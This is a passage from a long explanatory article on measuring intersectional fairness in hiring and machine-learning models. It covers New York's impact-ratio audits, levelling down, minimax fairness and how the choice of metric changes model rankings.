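Auditing one tool at a time leaves another gap. Roy and colleagues describe hiring as a sequence of steps in which an early disadvantage carries through to the final decision. Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen résumés and another to score video interviews, and a group has an impact ratio of 0.85 at each step. Both tools pass, but the group gets through both steps at about 72% of the most selected group's rate.

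### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

The city's second sample is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic men and Pacific Islander men have the highest scoring rate, 75%, and Asian women have the lowest, 25%, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Scoring above the median and scoring at or below it give the same ε here, 1.10, because the highest and lowest rates add to 100%. γ is 0.024 and comes from Hispanic men, of whom 12 out of 16 scored above the median, four more than the average rate would give. White men and Asian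 women have the largest shortfalls, three applicants each.

The median is a convenient cutoff for an auditor who doesn't know how employers will use the scores, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same average score and the scores in both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. An employer who interviews only people scoring at least one point above average would interview 15.9% of the first group and 2.3% of the second, a ratio of 0.14, which the published audit would not show.

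### Leaving out the smallest categories

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé sample, this applies to Native American women (0.7%), Native American men (0.9%) and Pacific Islander women (1.2%). Without them, ε is 0.216 and the lowest impact ratio is 0.806, for Black men, so the tool now passes the four-fifths rule it had failed.

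An auditor who excludes a category must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's size and selection rate, so a careful reader can calculate its ratio. This safeguard doesn't help a reader who looks only for the lowest published ratio.

The 2% limit is also a poor guide to which rates are reliable, because it depends on a category's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In the culture-fit sample, the categories for Pacific Islander men and women have only four people each, but the auditor must include both because each makes up 2.4% of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,999 people, even though that is enough to estimate a selection rate of about 50% to within roughly 2 percentage points. The size weight in γ has the same fault, but it shrinks a small group's score gradually instead of removing the group.

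The ratios also exclude people of unknown sex or race. The résumé sample includes 250 of them, a larger group than 10 of the 14 categories.

### The same ratio for other rates

The min-max ratio, the lowest subgroup value divided by the highest, extends the impact ratio to other fairness metrics. In an example from *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, a model accepts 94.4% of qualified people in the best-off subgroup and 50% in the worst-off, giving a ratio of 0.53.

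The paper adapts the idea to several kinds of system:

| Type of system | Calculated for each subgroup | How the subgroups are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions, with true labels known | True positive rate, false positive rate | Lowest divided by highest |
| Several possible outputs | Share of people who get each output | Lowest divided by highest for each output, then the worst of these ratios |
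| A continuous output, such as a predicted salary | The distribution of outputs | Largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between any two subgroups |
| A ranked list | Share of the top *k* places divided by share of the population | Lowest divided by highest |
| A ranked list, with more attention going to higher places | Average attention per member | Lowest divided by highest |

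For a yes-or-no decision, the version for several outputs counts refusals as well as selections. Its result is e<sup>−ε</sup>, which gives the same information as differential fairness. The version that counts only selections gives the lowest impact ratio in a New York audit.

The measure for ranked lists would solve the problem with the median. If the employer selects the top *k*, a subgroup's share of those places divided by its share of the population equals its selection rate divided by the average selection rate. The average cancels when the auditor divides one subgroup's value by another's, which leaves an ordinary impact ratio at that cutoff. An auditor could report this ratio for the top 5%, 10% and 25%, which would cover most of the ways employers use scores.

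True and false positive rates are harder to use in a hiring audit because they require knowing who would have done the job well, and an employer never finds this out about the people it rejected. As with selections and refusals, the ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If a model wrongly flags 1% of honest people in one subgroup and 3% in another, the ratio is 0.33, but the ratio of the shares it correctly does not flag (97% and 99%) is 0.98.

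The paper acknowledges that its subgroups can't represent people who belong partly to a group, and that age has to be divided into bands. It also suggests adding significance tests for small subgroups. New York's categories include people of two or more races but only two sexes. Roy and colleagues add that a single min-max ratio gives no detail about individual subgroups. The city avoids that problem by requiring employers to publish the full list of subgroup ratios.

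### Four-fifths outside employment law

Machine-learning papers and software often treat a ratio of 0.8 as the line between a fair and an unfair model. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that can calculate the ratio, warns against this. It says the 0.8 rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and even there a ratio below 0.8 is only initial evidence. A plaintiff must still link the disparity to the alleged discrimination, and a court looks at the details of the case.

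The opposite mistake is to treat a ratio above 0.8 as legal protection. Fairlearn warns that this gives developers a false sense of safety, because a practice can pass the 0.8 threshold and still be unlawful, or be lawful and still be unfair. Trying to correct a disparity is also legally risky. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well.

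The number 0.8 also has no special meaning in other settings. A 20% shortfall in selection for interviews may be tolerable at a first screening stage, but a program that detected cancer 20% less often in one group would be alarming. Because the rule counts only the favourable outcome, it can't handle cases where the unfavourable outcome causes the harm, such as fraud flags.

### Enforcement in New York

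The city's rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. For the next two years, the department did little to find employers who ignored them. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

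Among 32 companies that both offices reviewed, the department found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

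Those cases are hard to judge from outside because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need an audit. A missing audit may mean that the employer is breaking the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it has decided its tool doesn't count. Published audits can't show how the city's hiring tools treat people in general, because nobody knows how many tools are missing from them.

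The department has since become more assertive. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he had emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech the week before. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, extra staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale is a law firm that sells this kind of advice, so it has a reason to stress the risk. But the extra staff could matter, since the main failure the state audit found was that the department didn't notice violations.

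### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has moved in the other direction. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several agencies, including the EEOC, said that existing civil rights law covers automated systems. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a protected group.

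On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office also objected that the guidelines pressured employers to make decisions based on race (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*).

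Until then, a plaintiff who showed that a specific policy caused a significant disparity could make the employer justify it. The plaintiff could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The opinion would change each step:

- The employer would only have to show that the practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related from the start.
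- The plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

Under this reading, an impact ratio of 0.5 would prove little by itself, because it measures only an effect, not intent or cause. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue over it.

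The EEOC has begun to roll back the rules New York borrowed from. In July 2026 it voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece defending the reports, urged readers to comment before the 24 August deadline. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the agency's proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule, was with the White House for review.

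Withdrawing the federal guidelines wouldn't end New York's audits, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rules and cites the guidelines only to note that they are consistent with it. The audits' race and sex categories depend more on federal policy, because the city's rules define them as the ones employers must report on the EEO-1. If the federal government abolishes that requirement, the city will probably have to write its own list of races and sexes.

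## Face images and psychometric texts: disparity reduced by levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a disparity by making some group worse off without making the worst-off group better off. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) argue that levelling down can improve a model's differential fairness score, and they looked for it in models trained on face images, tweets and psychometric texts.

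They begin by comparing two models on the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive true label whom a model labels positive. The first model has rates of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off. The second has rates of 65% and 95%, so it is better for both groups. But ε calculated from these rates is 0.18 for the first and 0.38 for the second, so the first counts as fairer.

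The first model also has less disparity under subgroup fairness. If the two groups are equally large, γ is 0.025 for the first model and 0.075 for the second. Both measures account only for how far apart the rates are, not how high they are, and comparing groups with the average instead of with each other doesn't change this.

The measures do differ in how they score levelling down against the alternative. Suppose a lender approves 80% of a majority and 40% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. It could halve the gap by approving fewer people in the majority or more in the minority:

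| Change | Majority | Minority | γ | ε, approvals only | ε, approvals and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 0.036 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Approve fewer in the majority | 60% | 40% | 0.018 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Approve more in the minority | 80% | 60% | 0.018 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

γ is the same after either change. ε favours helping the minority if only approvals count. Under the full definition, which also counts refusals, it favours levelling down, because the majority's low refusal rate was what made the ratio large.

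### Four datasets and five training methods

Maheshwari and colleagues used four datasets, each with four protected attributes:

| Dataset | Contents | What the model predicts | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 face images | Whether the person is smiling | Sex, youth, attractiveness, pale skin |
| Twitter Hate Speech | About 32,400 tweets in English | Whether a tweet is hate speech | Age, race, gender, country |
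| Numeracy | 8,502 written responses | How well the writer understands numbers | Gender, race, age, income |
| Anxiety | The same collection | How anxious the writer is | Gender, race, age, income |

Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 intersectional subgroups. The paper gives 63 for the Twitter data, apparently from a formula printed as *p*<sup>3</sup> − 1. The formula was probably meant to be 3<sup>*p*</sup> − 1, which gives 80 because it also counts groups defined by only some of the attributes.

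The researchers trained the same small neural network in five ways:

- **Unconstrained** training only maximises accuracy.
- **Adversarial** training adds a second network that tries to guess people's protected attributes, and the first network learns to prevent this.
- **FairGrad** changes how much each group counts during training, depending on how fairly the model currently treats it.
- **INLP** repeatedly trains a classifier to predict the protected attributes, then removes the information that the classifier used.
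- **Fair MixUp** trains the model on blends of examples from different groups.

They chose each method's settings to do well on ε and averaged the results over five runs. These are the false positive rates on CelebA. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Best-off group | Worst-off group | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
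| Unconstrained | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| FairGrad | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Fair MixUp | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

FairGrad is the clearest case of levelling down. The best-off and worst-off groups both had higher false positive rates than under unconstrained training, yet ε fell from 0.36 to 0.34. However, only the best-off group's rate clearly changed, since the changes in the worst-off group's rate and in ε were smaller than the spread between runs.

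The drop in ε is small because Maheshwari and colleagues calculated it from the share of negative cases that the model got right (92% and 64% for the unconstrained model). The ratio of the false positive rates fell much further, from 4.5 to 2.8. An auditor who used the full definition of ε would have reported a drop from 1.50 to 1.02, which is a large improvement in fairness, even though the constrained model was worse for both groups.

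### How often a lower ε hid a loss

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that gains in fairness on earlier measures hide levelling down, but their tables show that this happened less often than the conclusion suggests. Four fairness methods, four datasets and two rates (true and false positive) give 32 comparisons with unconstrained training. The worst-off group did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons in which ε fell. It did worse in two, and in the other it did no better while the best-off group did slightly worse. The worst-off group did worse in all 12 comparisons in which ε rose.

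Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the count applies only to the researchers' lenient way of calculating ε. On this count, levelling down still seems to have been a risk in these experiments rather than the usual result. The researchers report more cases because they include any method that leaves either the best-off or the worst-off group worse off than unconstrained training does. INLP on CelebA counts as levelling down by that rule, although it lowered the worst-off group's false positive rate by two points and raised the best-off group's by only one.

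A more robust finding is that the fairness methods helped the worst-off group less as the number of attributes grew. On CelebA with one attribute, every method did much better for that group than unconstrained training, and the best improved the group's rate by 26 points. With all four attributes, only adversarial training beat unconstrained training, by 3 points. On Numeracy with one attribute, FairGrad and adversarial training did much better than unconstrained training on true positive rates, but with three attributes only INLP did better.

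The worst-off group's rate also got worse under every method. The researchers attribute this to smaller subgroups, which give a model fewer examples to learn from. Part of the change is arithmetic, because when a group is split, at least one subgroup does as badly as the whole group or worse, but that doesn't explain why the advantage over unconstrained training disappeared.

They also point out that overall accuracy can hide harm to a subgroup. With many subgroups, most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off, so accuracy for both can fall a lot without much effect on overall accuracy.

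### A measure that mixes the gap with the level

To detect levelling down, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure called α-intersectional fairness, in which lower values are supposed to be fairer. It is a weighted average of two terms. With *w* for the weight, the printed formula amounts to

*w* × (worst-off group's error rate) + (1 − *w*) × (best-off group's error rate / worst-off group's error rate).

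The first term is sensible, because it rises whenever the worst-off group does worse. The second runs the wrong way. It equals 1 when the groups have equal error rates and falls as the gap between them grows, so a larger gap makes a model look fairer. Subtracting the ratio from 1 would fix the direction. The paper's two opening models show how much depends on this:

| | 50% and 60% | 65% and 95% |
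|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group's error rate | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Ratio of error rates, as printed | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| One minus the ratio | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Score with equal weights, as printed | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Score with equal weights, using one minus the ratio | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Under the printed formula, the second model is fairer at every weight. But in the paper's worked example, the order changes at a weight of about 0.81, which happens only if the formula uses one minus the ratio.

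The reported results follow the printed formula. For CelebA, the formula gives 0.29 for the unconstrained model and 0.37 for FairGrad, close to the reported 0.31 and 0.40. If it used one minus the ratio instead, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.52, and FairGrad would look fairer than the unconstrained model. The measure detected the levelling down partly because its second term gave FairGrad a worse score for narrowing the gap.

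The paper also says that the measure ranks models in the same order as ε when the first term has no weight. On CelebA, Fair MixUp had the highest ε of the five methods, but the paper reports that it was the least unfair with that weighting.

The measure remains unreliable even with the corrected formula. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.5 by default, 0.75 when errors harm some groups more or when data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable, and 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes. At all three weights, the corrected measure gives a better score to the model with rates of 50% and 60%, which is the mistake they wanted to avoid.

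As reported, the equal-weight score is also a poor guide to how the worst-off group fares. Across the same 32 comparisons, the score and that group's results moved in the same direction 15 times and in opposite directions 12 times. The group rates are the more reliable evidence here, and the equal-weight score adds little to them.

An earlier abstract on the same idea, *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness*, proposed a weighted harmonic mean of relative and absolute performance. A single number, however averaged, can't show whether a change came from the gap between groups or from their level of performance. Publishing the best-off and worst-off groups' rates alongside ε or γ would show which.

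### The objection to strict equality

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the old philosophical problem of levelling down to algorithms. A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake and values nothing else. If some people have public housing and others don't, abolishing it makes them equal, so a strict egalitarian must call that an improvement. The levelling-down objection is that a change can't be an improvement if it is better for nobody.

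Few philosophers are strict egalitarians, who value equality alone. Most who value equality also value welfare, which gives them a reason to prefer improving outcomes for the worst-off to levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by accident, because their measures capture only the gap between groups.

Their main example is a program that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could proceed in two steps:

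1. They reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". The program catches more cancers among Black patients, at the cost of some unnecessary scans.
2. If a gap remains, they reclassify the least certain "high risk" white patients as "low risk". The program now misses more cancers among white patients and catches no more among Black patients.

The second step is levelling down, and it reduces the measured gap just as the first does. Training for equality and accuracy together encourages both steps, because changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Closing the whole gap by raising the worse-off group would require changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

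Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. That alone doesn't prove levelling down, since the fall might have been necessary for the rise. They also note that the usual reports give only the gap, so a reader can't tell who gained and who lost. Similarly, the penalties made the census networks trained by Foulds and colleagues correctly label fewer high earners, but the results don't show which subgroups lost those labels.

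Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v Thompson* (1971). Comparing rates of pool access would show no disparity between Black and white residents, but it would miss the harm the city did by showing that it would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

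### Raising the worst-off group directly

Minimax fairness, also called max-min fairness, drops the comparison between groups. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable if they improve the position of the worst-off. As Gohar and Cheng describe it, the developer picks the model *f* that minimises

max over groups *s* of (average loss of *f* on group *s*).

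Under minimax fairness, the better of the two opening models is the one with rates of 65% and 95%, because its worst-off group has a rate of 65% rather than 50%. Harming the best-off group can't improve the minimax score. The min-max ratio used in hiring audits has a similar name, but it is a relative measure, so levelling down can improve it.

Minimax fairness also has drawbacks. It ranks rates of 51% and 51% above rates of 50% and 95%, even though one group loses 44 points so that the other can gain one. It ranks 65% and 66% equal to 65% and 95%, so a developer needs a second criterion to break ties. And if the subgroups are small, one may have the worst observed rate by chance.

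Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a less demanding version, the minimum rate constraint. The developer chooses a rate that every group must reach, such as catching at least 80% of future cancers, then looks for the most accurate model that meets it. They tested this on the Adult census data by setting a separate cutoff for each sex. As they raised the required rate of high-income labels, the women's rate climbed to match the men's without the men's rate falling, and then both rose together.

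Achieving parity in this way reduced accuracy more than the standard method did. A partial version gave women the same rate as standard parity training, left the men's rate unchanged, and was more accurate than standard parity. These results come from the training data, so they show what is possible but not how well it would carry over to new people. Someone must also decide what rate is acceptable, which Mittelstadt and colleagues consider an advantage because they think mathematical convenience shouldn't settle that question.

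### When relative position matters

The objection to levelling down is strongest for goods that one person can have without depriving another, such as an accurate cancer test, but many decisions don't involve goods of that kind. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering an advantaged group can be justified when a good is scarce or when an entrenched advantage blocks other people's opportunities. Their example is American college sport, where prestigious men's teams receive far more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so equality requires giving the men's teams less.

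The two opening models look different in a competition. Suppose each group has 1,000 qualified applicants, the model decides who passes a first screening, and the employer picks 100 of those who pass at random for interviews. Ignoring unqualified applicants, the results are:

| | Worst-off group passes | Best-off group passes | Worst-off group's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 500 | 600 | 45 |
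| Second model | 650 | 950 | 41 |

More people from both groups pass the screening under the second model, but the worst-off group gets fewer interviews. The ratio between the groups' pass rates determines how the limited interviews are divided, so the first model, which has the lower ε, is the better choice here. A developer using minimax fairness would choose the second model if they applied the criterion to the screening, and the first if they applied it to the interviews.

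This reply defends relative measures only where position affects what people eventually get. A strict egalitarian would say that the gap is bad even when it has no such effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the practical justifications rarely apply to current fairness methods, because a classifier usually has no information about how many places, loans or scans are available. But the people who deploy a hiring tool know how many places are available, so they can work out whether position affects what applicants eventually get.

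Levelling down can also be a temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the advantaged group until the model works acceptably for everyone, since a company has a reason to fix a product that is worse for its largest group of customers.

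### Methods that try to avoid levelling down

More training data for small subgroups could help them without hurting anyone else. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, made artificial examples by blending real ones from larger groups. For Black men under 45, they combined examples from Black men, men under 45 and Black people under 45. They tuned the blend until the artificial examples resembled real ones, then trained a model on equal numbers from every subgroup. These are the false positive rates for the best-off and worst-off groups:

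| Dataset | Unconstrained | With added data | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.06 and 0.34 | 0.02 and 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Twitter Hate Speech | 0.18 and 0.46 | 0.06 and 0.36 | 0 |
| Numeracy | 0.21 and 0.46 | 0.14 and 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Anxiety | 0.25 and 0.51 | 0.13 and 0.35 | −0.03 |

Both groups had fewer false positives on all four datasets, and ε fell too. The researchers conclude that the method avoids levelling down. That is true of false positives, but a model can reduce those by giving fewer positive labels. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and it didn't change on the Twitter data, so if the overall false positive rate fell, the true positive rate must have fallen by about as much. In that case, the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets but missed more hate speech. On CelebA, the true positive rate must have fallen by 10 points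 more than the false positive rate. The paper doesn't report which groups had the lower true positive rates.

The same experiment included a network trained with a penalty on ε. Its ε was no lower than the unconstrained model's on any dataset, and on Numeracy the worst-off group's false positive rate rose from 0.46 to 0.61. This isn't a fair test of the penalty, because Maheshwari and colleagues chose the settings using their own mixed score.

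Recent work has found levelling down in other methods and outside the laboratory. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined threshold optimisation, which adjusts a trained model's cutoffs, and found that it met its fairness constraint by lowering every group's performance by a similar amount. A method that must equalise true and false positive rates without retraining the model can't do better for any group than the model can do for the hardest one. An audit could therefore report a real gain in fairness even though the model had become worse for every group.

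*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but it also made ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures did not require total views to stay the same.

The obvious remedy is to write that requirement down. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) judges methods for image classifiers and for large models that handle both images and text on two criteria, the disparity between groups and any loss of performance that the fairness method causes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal expected benefits while giving each group a floor, the benefit it would have had without any fairness requirement.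 (The text says that no group may be "better off" than that, but its argument works only with "worse off".)

Such a floor prevents levelling down, but it may also prevent equality. If no available model can catch more than 65% of cancers in one group, and the current model catches 95% in another, equal rates would require missing cancers that doctors could have found. The developer must then accept a gap for now. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to remedies outside the model, such as collecting better data or paying for more cancer screening. Fairness methods that work only with existing data leave these out.

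## Seven income models ranked in 2026: how the reference point changes the order

Which of several models looks fairest can depend on how an auditor combines the subgroups' rates into a single score. Monnier and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Base Metric*, a paper for the FAccT conference in June 2026. They trained seven models on the Adult census data and ranked them with different formulas. Each model ranked fairest under at least one formula.

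### Three choices behind a single score

An auditor starts with a rate for each subgroup, such as the share of its high earners whom the model identifies. Lum and colleagues coined the name meta-metric for a formula that reduces these rates to one number. Monnier and colleagues break such a formula into three choices:

1. What to compare each subgroup with. It can be every other subgroup or an average, and the comparison can be a difference or a ratio.
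2. How to combine the gaps. The auditor can keep only the largest, add them up, square them before adding, or count what share of them exceed a cutoff.
3. Whether to weight the gaps, so that some count for more than others.

γ and ε fit into this scheme as follows:

| Choice | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Population average | Every other subgroup |
| Difference or ratio | Difference | Ratio, as a logarithm |
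| Combination | Largest | Largest |
| Weight | Share of the population | None |

The scheme covers three of the four differences between the measures. The fourth, whether refusals count as well as acceptances, concerns the rates that go into the formula.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos had already broken fairness measures into components in a similar way in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024). Their table lists subgroup fairness as a weighted mean of the gaps, but Kearns and colleagues use the largest weighted gap. At University X, adding the weighted gaps would give 0.081, three times the actual γ of 0.027.

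In software, the reference point can be a single setting. Fairlearn compares groups with each other by default but can compare them with the overall rate instead. Either way, it reports the largest disparity without weighting it by group size.

One formula in the scheme, mutual information, does not make this comparison. It measures how much an auditor learns about a person's result from knowing their subgroup, and it is zero when all subgroups have the same rate. Because it averages over people, larger subgroups count for more. If one of four equal subgroups has a rate of 10% and the others 90%, the mutual information is 0.286 (in natural logarithms). If the badly treated subgroup shrinks to 1% of the population, it falls to 0.017, much as γ falls from 0.15 to 0.008. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) use mutual information as a training penalty in *MIFair*. They tried it on face images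 in which one subgroup of women was hundreds of times as large as another, so the smaller one had very little influence on the penalty.

An auditor can explicitly give more weight to large subgroups, to limit noise, or to small ones, to protect minorities. An auditor who compares pairs of subgroups can also give more weight to pairs that differ on more attributes. A gap between Black men and Black women then counts for less than an equal gap between white men and Black women, which is hard to justify if the concern is sexism.

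Himmelreich and colleagues point out that weighting a group by its share of the data discourages auditors from collecting more data on small groups. Suppose a model performs 70 percentage points worse for a minority than it does overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted score is 0.007. If the auditor collects more minority records and the share rises to 20%, the score rises to 0.14 even though the gap is unchanged. Taking the shares from a census instead would avoid this.

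### Two different averages

Monnier and colleagues describe the second reference point as the mean of all subgroups, but their formula uses the rate over the whole population. The two are the same only if the subgroups are equally large or the differences in size happen to cancel out. Suppose three subgroups have a rate of 90% and the fourth has a rate of 10%. The mean of the four rates is always 70%, and the worst-off subgroup is always 60 points below it. The population average depends on how large that subgroup is:

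| Worst-off subgroup's share | Population average | Its distance from that average | Distance of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 79.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 70% | 60 points | 20 points |
| 70% | 34% | 24 points | 56 points |

(The other three subgroups divide the rest of the population equally.)

In the last row, the subgroups farthest from the average are the three that the system treats well. An auditor who looks only at the size of the largest gap would then be looking at the wrong people. The first row is more typical. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, note that minorities will far more often show the largest deviation, because the majority has the most influence on the average. (They call this comparison "one-vs-all", a name that Monnier and colleagues give to comparing every pair.)

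A subgroup's influence on the average true positive rate depends on how many of its members have a positive true label, which in the Adult data means a high income. The nine high-earning young Black women whom Roy and colleagues counted would hardly affect that average.

### Four profiles with the same extremes

Before turning to real models, Monnier and colleagues ranked five invented profiles, each a set of rates for four subgroups. The profile with equal rates ranked fairest under every formula. In the other four, the rates range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the largest pairwise gap is always 0.8 and can't distinguish them. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) make the same objection in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*.

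These rates show how such profiles can differ when the four subgroups are equally large:

| Profile | Rates | ε | γ over the four subgroups | Sum of distances from the average | Sum of pairwise gaps | Pairs more than 0.3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apart | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3 of 6 |
| Two blocks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 4 of 6 |
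| Even spread | 0.9, 0.63, 0.37, 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 2.66 | 3 of 6 |
| Two in the middle | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 5 of 6 |

ε is the logarithm of 0.9/0.1 in every row, and counting refusals gives the same ratio. γ separates the first profile from the rest. The average there is 0.7, so the badly treated subgroup is 0.6 below it and scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. In the second profile, the average is 0.5, and each subgroup scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. By γ, the system that mistreats one subgroup is therefore less fair than the system that mistreats two.

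The order under γ can reverse if the auditor includes single-attribute groups. Suppose the two subgroups with a rate of 0.1 are Black women and white women. Women as a whole are then half the population and have a rate 0.4 below the average, so they score 0.20, and γ rises from 0.10 to 0.20. In the first profile, if only Black women have a rate of 0.1, women have a rate of 0.5 and score 0.10, so γ stays at 0.15. But if the two subgroups with a rate of 0.1 are Black women and white men, every single-attribute group has a rate of 0.5, which equals the population average, and γ stays at 0.10. ε is 2.197 in all three cases.

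Changing only the reference point can also reverse the order. When the auditor adds up distances from the average, one subgroup set apart from the rest is worse than an even spread (1.20 against 1.06), but the even spread is worse when the auditor adds up pairwise gaps (2.66 against 2.40).

If the auditor squares the gaps before adding them and the subgroups are equal in size, the ranking of profiles is the same for both reference points. This is because the sum of squared pairwise gaps always equals the number of subgroups times the sum of squared distances from their mean. In the two-block profile, four pairs are 0.8 apart, which gives 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. Each of the four subgroups is 0.4 from the mean, which gives 4 × (4 × 0.16) = 2.56. When subgroups differ in size, the rankings can disagree, but only if the auditor measures distances from the population average instead of the unweighted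 mean of the subgroups.

In the paper's own comparison, four formulas ranked the profiles in four different ways. One profile came first among the unequal ones when the researchers added up the squared pairwise gaps, and last when they counted the gaps above a cutoff. The "two in the middle" rates behave the same way. Monnier and colleagues could find formulas that ranked any two of the unequal profiles in either order.

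Sheng and colleagues propose the Gini coefficient of the subgroup rates, which takes every rate into account. But like ε, it depends on which outcome is measured. The profile with one subgroup apart has the lowest Gini coefficient of the four for acceptances (0.21) but the highest for refusals (0.50). The other three profiles have the same coefficient for both outcomes, and the highest of these is 0.40, for two blocks. Sheng and colleagues take the larger value across outcomes, so they would rank the profile with one subgroup apart least fair.

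### Seven models and ten subgroups

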